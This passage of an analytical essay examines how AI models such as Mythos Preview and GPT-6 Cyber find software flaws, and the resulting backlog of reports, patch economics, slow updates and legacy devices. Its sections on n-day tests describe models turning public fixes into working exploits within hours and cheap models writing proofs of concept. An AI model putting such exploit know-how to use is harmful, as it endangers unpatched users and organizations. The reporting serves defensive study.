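Chauvin gives two reasons. Nobody had searched most of this code for flaws before, so Mythos Preview found easy ones that earlier models would also have found if someone had run them on it. Severe flaws are also often easy to spot for anyone reading the right code, even when they are hard to exploit. Chauvin lists some exceptions, such as use-after-free bugs, race conditions (flaws that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order), and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. Chauvin is least sure how much models can still improve on cryptographic protocols.

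Chauvin calls the estimate a best guess. Searching the same code again with a better model would test it, and Firefox is the closest example of such a test. In November 2026, about half a year after Mozilla's big round of fixes, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed flaws in the browser. Mozilla rated them high severity and has begun to release fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

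Mythos Preview had found 180 high-severity flaws for Firefox 150. If GPT-6 Cyber then found all the remaining ones, there were 261 in total, and Mythos Preview had found 69% of them, just below Chauvin's range. Chauvin also counts flaws that earlier models and fuzzers had found, and including them here would raise the share. But GPT-6 Cyber probably missed some flaws, which would lower it.

Geer's column suggested another way to use such figures, by treating each round of fixes like a catch of frogs that nobody puts back. If two equally thorough searches find 180 flaws and then 81, each has caught about 55% of the flaws present when it began. The total would then be about 327, leaving about 66 high-severity flaws. The searches were probably not equally thorough, since GPT-6 Cyber is a newer model trained specifically for this work. If it caught a larger share than Mythos Preview did, fewer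 than 66 remain.

Both calculations treat the 81 as old flaws that Mythos Preview overlooked. Mozilla changed Firefox many times between April and November, so some of the 81 may be new. If so, Mythos Preview's search was more thorough than these figures suggest, and new code is a bigger source of flaws.

The drop from 180 to 81 supports Chauvin's view that serious flaws in Firefox are getting scarcer. It gives less support to Holley's hope of finding them all, because a later model still found 81 after Mozilla's search. Anyone with an equally good model could have found them too.

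The Linux kernel shows no sign of running out of flaws yet. Even after Mythos Preview had scanned it, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced more than 1,700 flaws in it. Some may have been known already, but even if only a tenth were new, that would be more than twice the number GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox. Holley claimed only that defenders could find every flaw in software like Firefox, and the Linux kernel may not be similar enough for that claim to apply.

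### Flaws in new code

So far the number of flaws has been fixed, but developers keep adding more. Suppose they add b flaws to a program each year, and defenders then find and fix a share r of everything in it. The number left after each year's search settles at

b(1 − r) / r

If developers add 100 flaws a year and defenders find half of all existing flaws each year, the number left after each search eventually settles at 100. If defenders find 90%, it settles at about 11. The supply never reaches zero, but it can stay small. Developers would have to add 900 flaws a year, nine times as many, to bring the number left back to 100.

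This calculation somewhat overstates the benefit to defenders, because the flaws that survive one search are likely to be hard to find, and the same model will probably miss them again the next year. It also counts flaws right after a search, when there are fewest. Just before each search, the program has another year's worth of new flaws.

New code also makes it harder to tell whether old flaws are running out, because a program with few old flaws can still need as many patches as ever. Geer suggested that a steady stream of patches might mean that flaws are dense. Another reader of Schneier's blog objected that their own projects had also received patches at a constant rate, but nearly all of those patches fixed newly released code.

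Of the 140 OpenBSD flaws that Ozment and Schechter studied, 53 entered with code that was added or changed after the first version. Within four years of each release, people had reported about six flaws per million lines in the original code, 21 in the code new to version 2.4, and none in the code new to version 2.8. Version 2.4 added encryption software, which may have attracted more attention from people looking for flaws. Shi and colleagues found that OpenBSD and Firefox became more secure as a whole, but that later developers didn't necessarily write more secure code. Most of the gain must then have come from removing old flaws.

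AI could raise b in two ways. Developers who use it can write much more code, and that code may have more flaws per line than a careful programmer's. Geer saw an early version of this problem in 2014, when colleagues reported web applications of more than two gigabytes with 20,000 variables. Only a machine could have written that code, so its flaws were machine-written too. Geer thought this might change the analysis but couldn't say in which direction.

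It is still uncertain whether attackers will have fewer flaws to use. If AI triples the amount of code and the number of flaws per line stays the same, the number of flaws developers add, b, rises from 100 to 300, and a search that finds 90% leaves about 33 flaws instead of 11. That is still far fewer than the 100 that remain when developers add 100 and defenders find half. But Holley fears that AI-written code will be so hard to follow that defenders will also find a smaller share of its flaws. If the share fell back to half, 300 would remain.

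Developers can also reduce b. Mozilla helped create Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and uses it for parts of Firefox. But Mozilla can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of older C++ code, and Rust prevents only some kinds of flaw. Scanning code before release covers more kinds, and Chauvin expects it to make new code largely free of vulnerabilities. In the model of one machine, a flaw caught before release never becomes part of N.

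## Whether fixing can keep pace with finding

In the model of one machine, a flaw counted as gone only once defenders had found and fixed it. AI has made flaws easy to find, but reporting one protects nobody until someone has confirmed it and released a tested fix.

Handling a single vulnerability report can take a lot of work. curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, listed the steps in *The pressure*, a post from May 2026: verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory, and discuss all this with the reporter and the rest of the security team.

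Models have reduced the work needed to fix a vulnerability, because they can build test cases that trigger it and draft patches and advisories. But someone who knows the program still has to decide whether a change is right and take responsibility for releasing it.

### The cost of a fix when searching is nearly free

The formula from Pesoli and colleagues divided the cost of generating, checking, repairing and triaging candidate reports by the number of real flaws among them. Their full model adds proof of impact, which means showing what an attacker could do with a flaw. It also breaks human work down into hours and wages. With the same hourly wage w for everyone, and g for the cost of generating one candidate, each fix costs

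(g + h_v × w) / π + (h_i + h_r + h_t) × w

where h_v is the hours needed to check one candidate and π the share of candidates that are real. The other hours apply only to real flaws: h_i for proving impact, h_r for the patch and its tests, and h_t for the maintainers' triage, review and release. Dividing the first part by π accounts for false candidates, which somebody also has to generate and check.

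Suppose, with invented figures, that everyone earns $150 an hour and one in five candidate vulnerabilities is real. Checking a candidate takes one hour, proving impact takes two, repair takes six, and the maintainers' part takes four. Finding each candidate costs $500 with an expert and $5 with a model.

| Cost per fix | Experts search | A model searches | A model searches, but only 5% of candidates are real | A model searches and cuts repair to one hour |
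|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating candidates | $2,500 | $25 | $100 | $25 |
| Checking them | $750 | $750 | $3,000 | $750 |
| Proving impact | $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Patch and tests | $900 | $900 | $900 | $150 |
| Triage, review, release | $600 | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| Total | $5,050 | $2,575 | $4,900 | $1,825 |

The model cuts the cost of a fix by about half, to $2,575. Of that, $2,550 pays for 17 hours of human work and $25 pays for the model, so a cheaper model would save almost nothing. If the share of the model's candidate vulnerabilities that are real falls to 5%, a fix costs nearly as much as it did when experts did the searching.

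The total also doesn't show who does the work. Whoever runs the model can spend the $25 and leave the other 17 hours of work to the maintainers, who in open-source projects are often volunteers. Pesoli and colleagues want companies that depend on open-source software to check their findings and write patches before reporting anything. If the finder also proves the impact, the maintainers' share in this example falls to four hours. A maintainer with 20 hours a week could then release five fixes a week instead of about one. Pesoli and colleagues would therefore judge a search by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time.

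Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports early in 2026. If checking each one took between half an hour and two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour, the checking cost between $5,600 and $56,000. Neither company has published how long the checking took, so this range shows only that checking can easily cost as much as running the model.

### Anthropic's backlog

By May 22, 2026, about six weeks after the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical severity. Most were in the partners' own software, where outsiders can't count the fixes. Anthropic was also scanning open-source projects and had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

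Anthropic said the number of patches was low because maintainers had not had much time, many were overloaded, and some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Several had asked for a slower pace. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found it strange that maintainers had patched so little and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it wouldn't explain in detail.

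Later figures help separate these reasons. The table covers flaws of every severity in open-source software. The May figures for reports and patches come from a copy of Anthropic's dashboard text at Openwall (2026), and the September ones from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | May 22 | Early September | November 2 |
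|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models had found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,298 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 1,877 | 4,458 |

Lack of time was part of the explanation, since the share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% in May to 18% in September. The share then fell to 12%. Over the summer, Anthropic reported about six flaws a day and maintainers patched three. In the next two months, maintainers patched almost four a day, but Anthropic reported about 50, and the backlog more than doubled.

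At four patches a day, clearing the backlog would take about three years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. That estimate probably overstates the problem, because many of the reports were only weeks old in November. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an outside check, so some will turn out to be false.

VulnCheck's harsher assessment of the same program, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that another 4,866 were with maintainers.

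*Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, compared the two counts and found that the 217 flaws are among Anthropic's 629, which includes every reported flaw that Anthropic knows has a released fix. By that count, maintainers fixed 208 flaws between September and November, so VulnCheck's figure of 15 badly understates the pace. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Anthropic wants its program to look successful, but by either count most of the reported flaws had no fix.

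The backlog begins before reports reach maintainers. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws, about 17%, and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,862 of those. Some of the rest are duplicates or flaws that nobody intends to fix, but Anthropic says many real ones are waiting because it and the firms lack capacity. Even with six security firms under contract, it can't check flaws as fast as its models find them.

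Delays in reporting flaws waste some of the work of finding them. Garrity, who writes VulnCheck's reports, identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Garrity thinks the number rose because other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, the overlap between searchers is now much higher than pre-AI studies suggested, and attackers may be finding some of these flaws too. But some of the duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's own scans found twice.

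### From false reports to real ones

Maintainers used to complain mostly about AI reports that described no real flaw. Before 2025, more than 15% of the reports that curl received described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, largely because people submitted long, plausible but wrong reports written by chatbots. curl had paid over $100,000 in rewards for 87 vulnerabilities since 2019, but it ended the payments in January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit such reports.

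The false reports were not yet a problem everywhere. HackerOne, which ran curl's reward program, found that reports to curl had risen sharply, while those to other open-source projects such as Ruby and Rails had stayed flat or fallen slightly. These are a vendor's figures about its own customers, and they cover only projects that paid rewards.

The reports improved in March 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos*, written that April, Stenberg reported that nearly all of them now showed signs of AI use, but most were good, and 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities. More of the others pointed to ordinary bugs worth fixing. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel, Python and Wireshark, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Josh Aas of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group describes a similar change in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices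 in an LLM World* (2026). He writes that AI reports in 2025 were often worthless, but that those in 2026 probably have a real bug behind them, even if they get its severity wrong.

Better reports gave curl's maintainers more work. By May the project was receiving more than one report a day, about twice as many as in 2025. At one a day, with 15–16% confirmed, it would have about 57 vulnerabilities to fix in a year and over 300 other reports to answer, compared with at most nine vulnerabilities and about 170 other reports at the 2025 rates. A detailed report also takes longer to reject than an obviously absurd one.

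Anthropic and curl's maintainers seem to disagree about how many of the models' findings are real. Anthropic's rate of 94.2% covers only findings that outside firms reviewed. It also counts as real any duplicates and bugs that maintainers decline to fix because, for example, attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. Since October, open-source projects have been able to request unreviewed findings through Anthropic's OSS Scanner. Of 34 such reports that curl had published by early November, nine were awaiting a decision. Of the other 25, 19 described no vulnerability and six (24%) described minor ones. That rate is far below 94.2% but better than curl's usual rate.

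The models also exaggerate severity. Garrity found that, of the flaws both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. Outside experts had mostly agreed with Mythos Preview's ratings in April, so the difference may come from what maintainers know about how people use their software. If the models rate nearly every flaw high or critical, maintainers can't rely on the ratings to decide which reports to read first and have to sort the reports themselves.

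### Companies and volunteers

Companies that fix their own code have kept up much better than open-source maintainers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. In a comparable period, open-source maintainers patched far fewer of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the fact that a company can change its own code at once, while an outsider has to report a flaw privately and wait for maintainers who may be volunteers. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. The companies in Glasswing also don't seem to have become slower at fixing flaws that outsiders report.

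Mozilla could assign more than 100 people to Firefox, while curl, also open source, has a small team and no company behind it. Stenberg, who normally works 50 hours a week on curl, was working more than ever in May and worried about the health of the other maintainers. With half of the release cycle left, the team had confirmed 12 vulnerabilities, already a record for one release cycle.

In October curl's maintainers shortened a release cycle because of one serious flaw, only the third since 2021 that they had rated high severity. Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the new version would fix it and 21 less severe flaws. Later that month about ten reports arrived each day for several days, according to Stenberg's newsletter, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Even at two hours per report, that is about 20 hours of work a day.

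curl has so far kept fixing the vulnerabilities it confirms, so a small team can keep pace for a while, but the team has had to put other work aside and the people involved are exhausted. Stenberg expected no relief for several months. The team may only have to get through one difficult period if curl is running out of old flaws, as Holley expects of Firefox, but it will need more people if new code keeps adding flaws and better models keep finding more.

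Aas expects a wide gap to open between projects. Those with enough money, staff and interest in security might remove as much as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. Aas presents this as a guess, which is hard to test because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities these projects started with. Most other projects would become easy to attack. Aas also thinks AI could narrow the gap between projects that use it, because Firefox has had fewer people looking for flaws than Chrome, and its developers can now find many that they used to miss.

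More funding could pay for more human review. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. The fund's effect depends on how much of it goes to people who check reports and fix bugs, because paying only for searches would make the queues longer. Stenberg wants companies that use curl to buy support contracts, which would pay for more developers.

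KIberblick runs a small scanning project that checks every finding and includes a reproducible demonstration in each report. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That rate is only roughly comparable with Anthropic's 12%, because KIberblick's sample is small, many of Anthropic's reports were only weeks old, and KIberblick has reason to praise its own method. Still, the higher rate is some evidence for the approach Pesoli and colleagues recommend, in which whoever finds a flaw also checks it.

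### Patches written by AI

AI may also shorten the queue by doing the repairs. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched real open-source programs for flaws that the organizers had planted. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finalists' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws and, without human help, correctly patched 43, or about four out of five of those they found. The contest did not require them to persuade a maintainer to accept the patches or release a new version.

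Xu and colleagues tested several designs for a patching system on 19 of the challenge's flaws, all in large Java programs. Each system received the program's source code, an input that crashed the program, the code change that had introduced the flaw, and a set of tests. A simple system followed fixed steps, while others let one or more models choose what to read and change. The best of these specialized systems used several GPT-5 agents working together and repaired 13 flaws. Claude Code, a general programming tool, repaired 16 but used far more computing. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, so current systems can probably repair more.

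Fixing a vulnerability is often harder in practice. When a flaw has been in a program for 16 years, somebody first has to find which change introduced it. A logic error may not cause a crash, so there is no simple sign that the patch has worked.

The study counted a patch as correct if the crash no longer happened and the program passed its tests. A wrong patch can meet both conditions. If a program crashes on a malformed image, a patch could stop the crash by rejecting every image of that type, and it would pass unless one of the tests opened a valid one. Another bad patch might block only the input the system received and leave the flaw open to slightly different inputs. The tool therefore fixed at most 16 of the 19 flaws, and it may have fixed fewer, depending on how thorough the tests were.

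As long as some patches that pass the tests are wrong, maintainers have to read all of them, because they can't tell in advance which ones. Pesoli and colleagues note that a maintainer can review one such change by hand, but a hundred make it hard to understand what the program now does. They want each patch to come with a test for the flaw and an explanation of what was unsafe, what the change does, and what it might break. This would reduce the four hours of maintainers' work in the example, which cheaper search and faster repair leave unchanged.

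People who submit AI-written code don't always supply such an explanation. In October, Stenberg complained that some contributors to curl sent long AI-generated descriptions of changes they apparently didn't understand. AI patches can thus add to the queue instead of shortening it. curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time.

Another way to shorten the queue is to remove a whole class of flaws at once, as Mozilla did when it froze Firefox's prototypes. Aas expects some projects to be overwhelmed if they fix flaws one by one, and recommends moving old code to languages such as Rust. AI makes this easier, especially for programs with thorough tests, but the rewritten code also needs review.

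### If the backlog leaks

With a list of confirmed but unfixed flaws, an attacker would not have to search for flaws or weed out false alarms. Many entries would include an input that triggers the flaw, which is a good start on an exploit.

How much a leak would help attackers depends on what they can already find. Suppose a list has 4,000 real flaws. If attackers would have found 10% of them anyway, the leak gives them 3,600 new ones. If their model is nearly as good as the defenders' and they would have found 90%, it gives them 400. A leak is therefore most dangerous while defenders have a head start, which is also when they are most likely to build up a long list. Stenberg pointed out in April that attackers could find many of curl's flaws with the same tools as everyone else, without waiting for a leak.

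Anthropic publishes very little about each unfixed flaw. Its ledger contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the finding, which doesn't reveal the details but lets outsiders check later that Anthropic hasn't altered them. Anthropic withholds the project's name and the type of flaw until the disclosure period ends. But the full reports have to reach outside reviewers and the maintainers of hundreds of projects, and any of them could let one leak. When curl briefly took reports through the code-hosting site GitHub, Stenberg found that the site sent the full text of each report by ordinary email and offered no way to turn this off.

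By convention, finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. Anthropic's policy follows this convention. The deadline stops companies from ignoring reports, but a volunteer with too many reports may miss it, and attackers could then read about an unfixed flaw.

curl has given up secrecy for most of its flaws. Since October 26 it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, as Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Anyone can now help to assess and fix them, and only the most serious reports stay private. Over 90% of past reports fell below that level. Attackers can read the public reports too, and may combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, as Mythos Preview did on Linux. The maintainers accepted this risk because they could no longer handle every report in private.

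## Unpatched machines: slow updates and legacy systems

A released fix protects only the machines that have installed it. The flaw remains on all the others, and attackers can now exploit it more easily because the fix shows them where it is.

### What attackers learn from a fix

Attackers can compare the old and new code to see what changed. With open-source software, they can often do this before users can get the fix, because developers add the change to the public source code days or weeks before releasing it in the program's next version. Mozilla keeps reports of serious flaws private in the meantime, but anyone can read the code change.

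*Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 26,803 vulnerabilities whose CVE records link to a fix on GitHub. In 97.1% of cases, the fix was in the public code before the CVE appeared. The median gap was 18 days and the mean was 147. During that time, attackers who watch the code can study the fix, while administrators who rely on CVEs don't yet know about the vulnerability. Some of those administrators may already have been safe, since developers sometimes release the fixed version before the CVE appears. The sample also leaves out most CVEs, since fewer than one record in ten links to a fix on GitHub.

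A fix can even endanger people who have installed it, if it leads attackers to a similar, unpatched flaw in the same software. Murphy and Stone describe a possible case from 2025, when Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software for organizations. Days later, Chinese state hackers began attacking through a similar flaw that Microsoft had not patched. The timing suggests that the hackers learned from the patch, but doesn't prove it.

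A fix is more dangerous to people who haven't installed it if attackers can easily turn it into an exploit. The chance that attackers do so is e in the model of one machine.

### Anthropic's n-day tests

That work used to take skilled people days or weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) reported how quickly Anthropic's models could do it.

They first used 18 security fixes that Mozilla had shipped for Firefox's JavaScript engine in versions 148 and 149. For each fix, a model received the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It did not receive the original report, the public advisory or Mozilla's test for the flaw, and it had no internet access.

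Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 14 of the 18 flaws and turned eight of those into exploits that ran arbitrary code. The first exploit took just under an hour. Mozilla had put the fix for that flaw into the public source code 18 days before it released Firefox 148, so an attacker with this model could have had a working exploit for more than two weeks before ordinary users could update. Firefox 148 also fixed flaws that another AI model, Opus 4.6, had found for defenders, and some of the eight exploits may use those flaws.

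The second test used 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026. Microsoft keeps the source code secret, so the models had to work from the finished program and Microsoft's short public advisories. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 18 of the flaws, for a total of about $2,200. It also built eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for about another $15,700, or about $2,000 each. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, the slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours.

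| | Firefox | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Source code available | Yes | No |
| Proofs of concept, Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Proofs of concept, Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Working exploits, Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits, Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview's first proof of concept | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Mythos Preview's slowest exploit | About 12 hours | About 6 hours |

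Luck doesn't explain these results. When the researchers repeated the first stage of the Firefox test 50 times, Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept every time for seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

The results also cast doubt on the common practice of using exploitability ratings to decide which updates can wait. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those, and a complete exploit for at least one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Microsoft bases its ratings on what human experts find difficult, so a company that postpones updates for "unlikely" flaws may remain exposed to some that a model can exploit easily.

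The tests were easier than a real attack. The JavaScript engine ran by itself, without the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would need a further flaw to take over the computer. The Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. Nobody had to find victims, deliver the exploit or avoid detection. The times also understate how long a typical attempt takes, because they are for the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, and the Windows times leave out about two hours of automated preparation. An attacker would have to run many attempts in parallel to match them.

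Even if a real attacker needed ten times as long, the slowest Windows exploit would take less than three days. The larger uncertainty is how many attackers can use such a model. Anthropic switched off the safeguards on its public models for these tests and had not released Mythos Preview to the public. But by September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which could build complete exploits.

### Cheaper models

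Tran and colleagues provide independent evidence from much cheaper models. Their system, PoCEvolve, reads a fix, writes a proof of concept and learns from its failures. They tested it on 190 known flaws in JavaScript packages, giving it the fix and the package but no description of the flaw. It succeeded on 58.4% of the flaws with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and on up to 85.3% with the newer Qwen3.7-Plus. Costs averaged between 3 and 25 cents per flaw.

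Most of the improvement came from the newer model. With a simple prompt and none of the special machinery, GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 19.5% of the flaws and Qwen3.7-Plus on 77.9%.

These flaws are easier to exploit than those in a browser or an operating system. Nearly a third of them only let an attacker make a program hang. Some are years old, so the newer model may have seen published exploits for them in its training data. But 28 of the flaws let an attacker run commands on the machine, and for those a proof of concept may already be most of what an attack requires.

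Murphy and Stone similarly report that one of them exploited several serious known flaws within hours, using only the much older Claude Sonnet 3.5, the flaws' public descriptions and the code's change history. Xiao and colleagues think that models have probably been able to build some n-day exploits for a while, and that the main change is that they can now build more of them, faster.

Tran and colleagues built their system for defenders. About 70% of the fixes they studied came without a test, so administrators had no ready way to check whether a machine was vulnerable or whether the update had worked. A proof of concept lets administrators check both, but only if they have time to run it.

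### How long installation takes

Firefox is close to the best case because it downloads updates automatically and the user only has to restart the browser. Even so, for the flaws that Xiao and colleagues tested, the median time between a fix appearing in the source code and its release was 19 days. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

Companies often delay updates on purpose because they have to test that a patch won't crash anything, and many patches require downtime. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and doesn't force them to restart until day 11. By comparison, Mythos Preview took about six hours to produce its slowest Windows exploit.

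Most organizations take longer than that to patch. In Verizon's 2026 report, which covers more than 13,000 organizations, the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to CyberScoop. The share of flaws in CISA's known-exploited catalog that the organizations had fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%.

The security company Qualys supplied some of the data. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, counts each flaw on each machine separately. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw as exploited, 35% of the affected machines still had it, compared with 27% the year before. About 9%, or 47 million cases, had no prospect of a fix any time soon. Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it, much shorter than 43 days. The two figures probably measure different things, since an organization can fix a flaw on most of its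 machines quickly and take weeks to reach the last few.

Abbasi thinks organizations did worse at patching because they had more to fix. They closed more cases than ever in 2025, but the number of cases had risen from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Some of that growth may come from Qualys monitoring more machines. Verizon suggests that there may be a limit on how fast any patching process can go if people have to approve each step. Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells software that automates those steps.

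When defenders use AI to find and fix flaws, they also create work for the people who install the fixes. Verizon's data show that organizations were already falling behind on this work before the surge in AI-found flaws, since the data end before the surge, as Help Net Security points out. But one update can fix many flaws, so the work doesn't grow in proportion to their number. Firefox 150, for example, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

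Faster exploits don't harm all of these organizations equally. Suppose attackers start work on the day a fix becomes public, and compare an exploit that takes 30 days with one that takes a single day:

| When the machine gets the fix | Days at risk if the exploit takes 30 days | Days at risk if it takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 day | 0 | 0 |
| After 14 days | 0 | 13 |
| After 43 days | 13 | 42 |
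| Never | All but the first 30 | All but the first |

In this example, a company that updates within two weeks used to be safe and no longer is. A machine that never gets the fix loses only 29 days of safety. Owners of such machines have more reason to worry that exploits are getting cheaper than that they arrive sooner. Over the years, developers have published fixes for many flaws that nobody wrote an exploit for, because an expert's time was worth more than the likely gain. At a few dollars or even a few thousand per exploit, many of those flaws become worth attacking.

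### Devices that get fixes late or never

Some equipment can't be patched even on a 43-day schedule. A factory may stop its control system for maintenance only at fixed times, and a hospital may have promised that a device will always be available. Often only the manufacturer can change the device's firmware, the software built into it. Xiao and colleagues expect industrial controls, medical devices and connected household products to become more exposed as exploits get cheaper.

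These devices also depend on a chain of suppliers. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that many other programs include. The fix was simple, and operators of ordinary web servers could install it quickly. But many industrial controllers and network firewalls also contained OpenSSL, in the web page administrators use to configure them. Owners of these devices had to wait for each manufacturer to adopt the new version, rebuild the firmware, test it and send it out. Murphy and Stone write that this took weeks, and never happened where the manufacturer had gone out of business.

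Home routers have the same problem, and few owners ever check for updates. Once a manufacturer ends support for a model, a fix to a shared component such as Linux may reveal a flaw in routers that never receive the fix.

Defenders should still fix flaws in shared components. Leaving the flaws alone would keep old routers a little safer, but only until attackers found them with their own models, and it would deny fixes to every machine that does update.

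Some legacy equipment is in less danger than the rest. An old controller with no internet connection is hard to reach, and attackers may not know how to profit from it. Even so, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an August 2026 open letter that hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted such attacks on the country's infrastructure within two years. In *Cyber chief*, the agency blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. Both warnings are forecasts, and some of the companies that signed the letter sell security products.

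### Organizations that lag behind

A machine can stay unpatched because of how the organization that owns it works, even when a fix is available, free and easy to install. This is the main concern of Murphy and Stone, who argue that we learn little about most companies by comparing the best attackers with the best defenders.

The first example is WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in May 2017 and encrypted the files on hundreds of thousands of computers. Two months earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited. The attack disrupted British hospitals and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but the attackers collected only about $250,000 in ransom. The damage from an unpatched flaw can therefore be thousands of times what the attacker earns.

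In 2017, attackers breached the credit agency Equifax through a software flaw it had tried to patch. The makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced the serious flaw on March 6. After an alert from the US government, Equifax warned its staff and patched within days, but it missed one application in an old part of its network. Attackers got in on May 13, stayed unnoticed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. A congressional report found that Equifax had relied on its employees to know what software each application used. Years before the attack, an audit had recommended automatic patching and a proper inventory, but the company had done neither.

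Equifax was a large company with a security team, and its attackers worked for the Chinese state. Most organizations have weaker defenses but have never faced such capable attackers. Murphy and Stone expect AI to give less skilled attackers some of the same abilities.

They also dispute that a company can reasonably wait to spend the money until attacks become more common. If many companies wait, they will all try to hire the same few experts at once. Modernizing old systems also takes years. Equifax spent two years on its plan before the attack and still missed several of its main goals. A company that reacts to its first serious attack may therefore suffer several more before its defenses improve.

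British organizations appear to be improving their security slowly. In the government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 34% of businesses and 20% of charities had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. The figure for businesses was 32% in the previous edition, according to Murphy and Stone. The share of businesses using two-factor authentication rose from 40% to 47%, while the share that trained staff stayed at 19%. Only 22% said that security was a major consideration when they bought software.

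A small firm whose laptops update themselves may be fully up to date without an update policy, and Equifax missed a server despite having one. The 34% figure is therefore better evidence of how much attention businesses pay to updates than of how many machines are vulnerable.

Two Equifax-style cases can't show how often such failures happen, and Murphy and Stone wrote before models like Mythos Preview existed. But Verizon's figures on late patching cover thousands of organizations and support the same conclusion. AI may help with Equifax's specific mistake, since a model can analyze network traffic and logs to find forgotten machines. Murphy and Stone accept this, but note that every company's network is different, so somebody has to pay to adapt the tool to each one.

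### When the remedy is replacement

Sometimes nobody can write a patch. Encryption and digital signatures depend on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for an attacker to solve. If someone finds a shortcut, even a program with no coding mistakes is vulnerable, and its owner has to switch to a different algorithm.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had each found weaknesses of this kind in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They didn't name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and they said the public was in no immediate danger. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to finish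 switching to these standards in several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

Outsiders can't check the findings, but there is evidence beyond the companies' word. Two days earlier, Britain's NCSC had confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms in current use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels.

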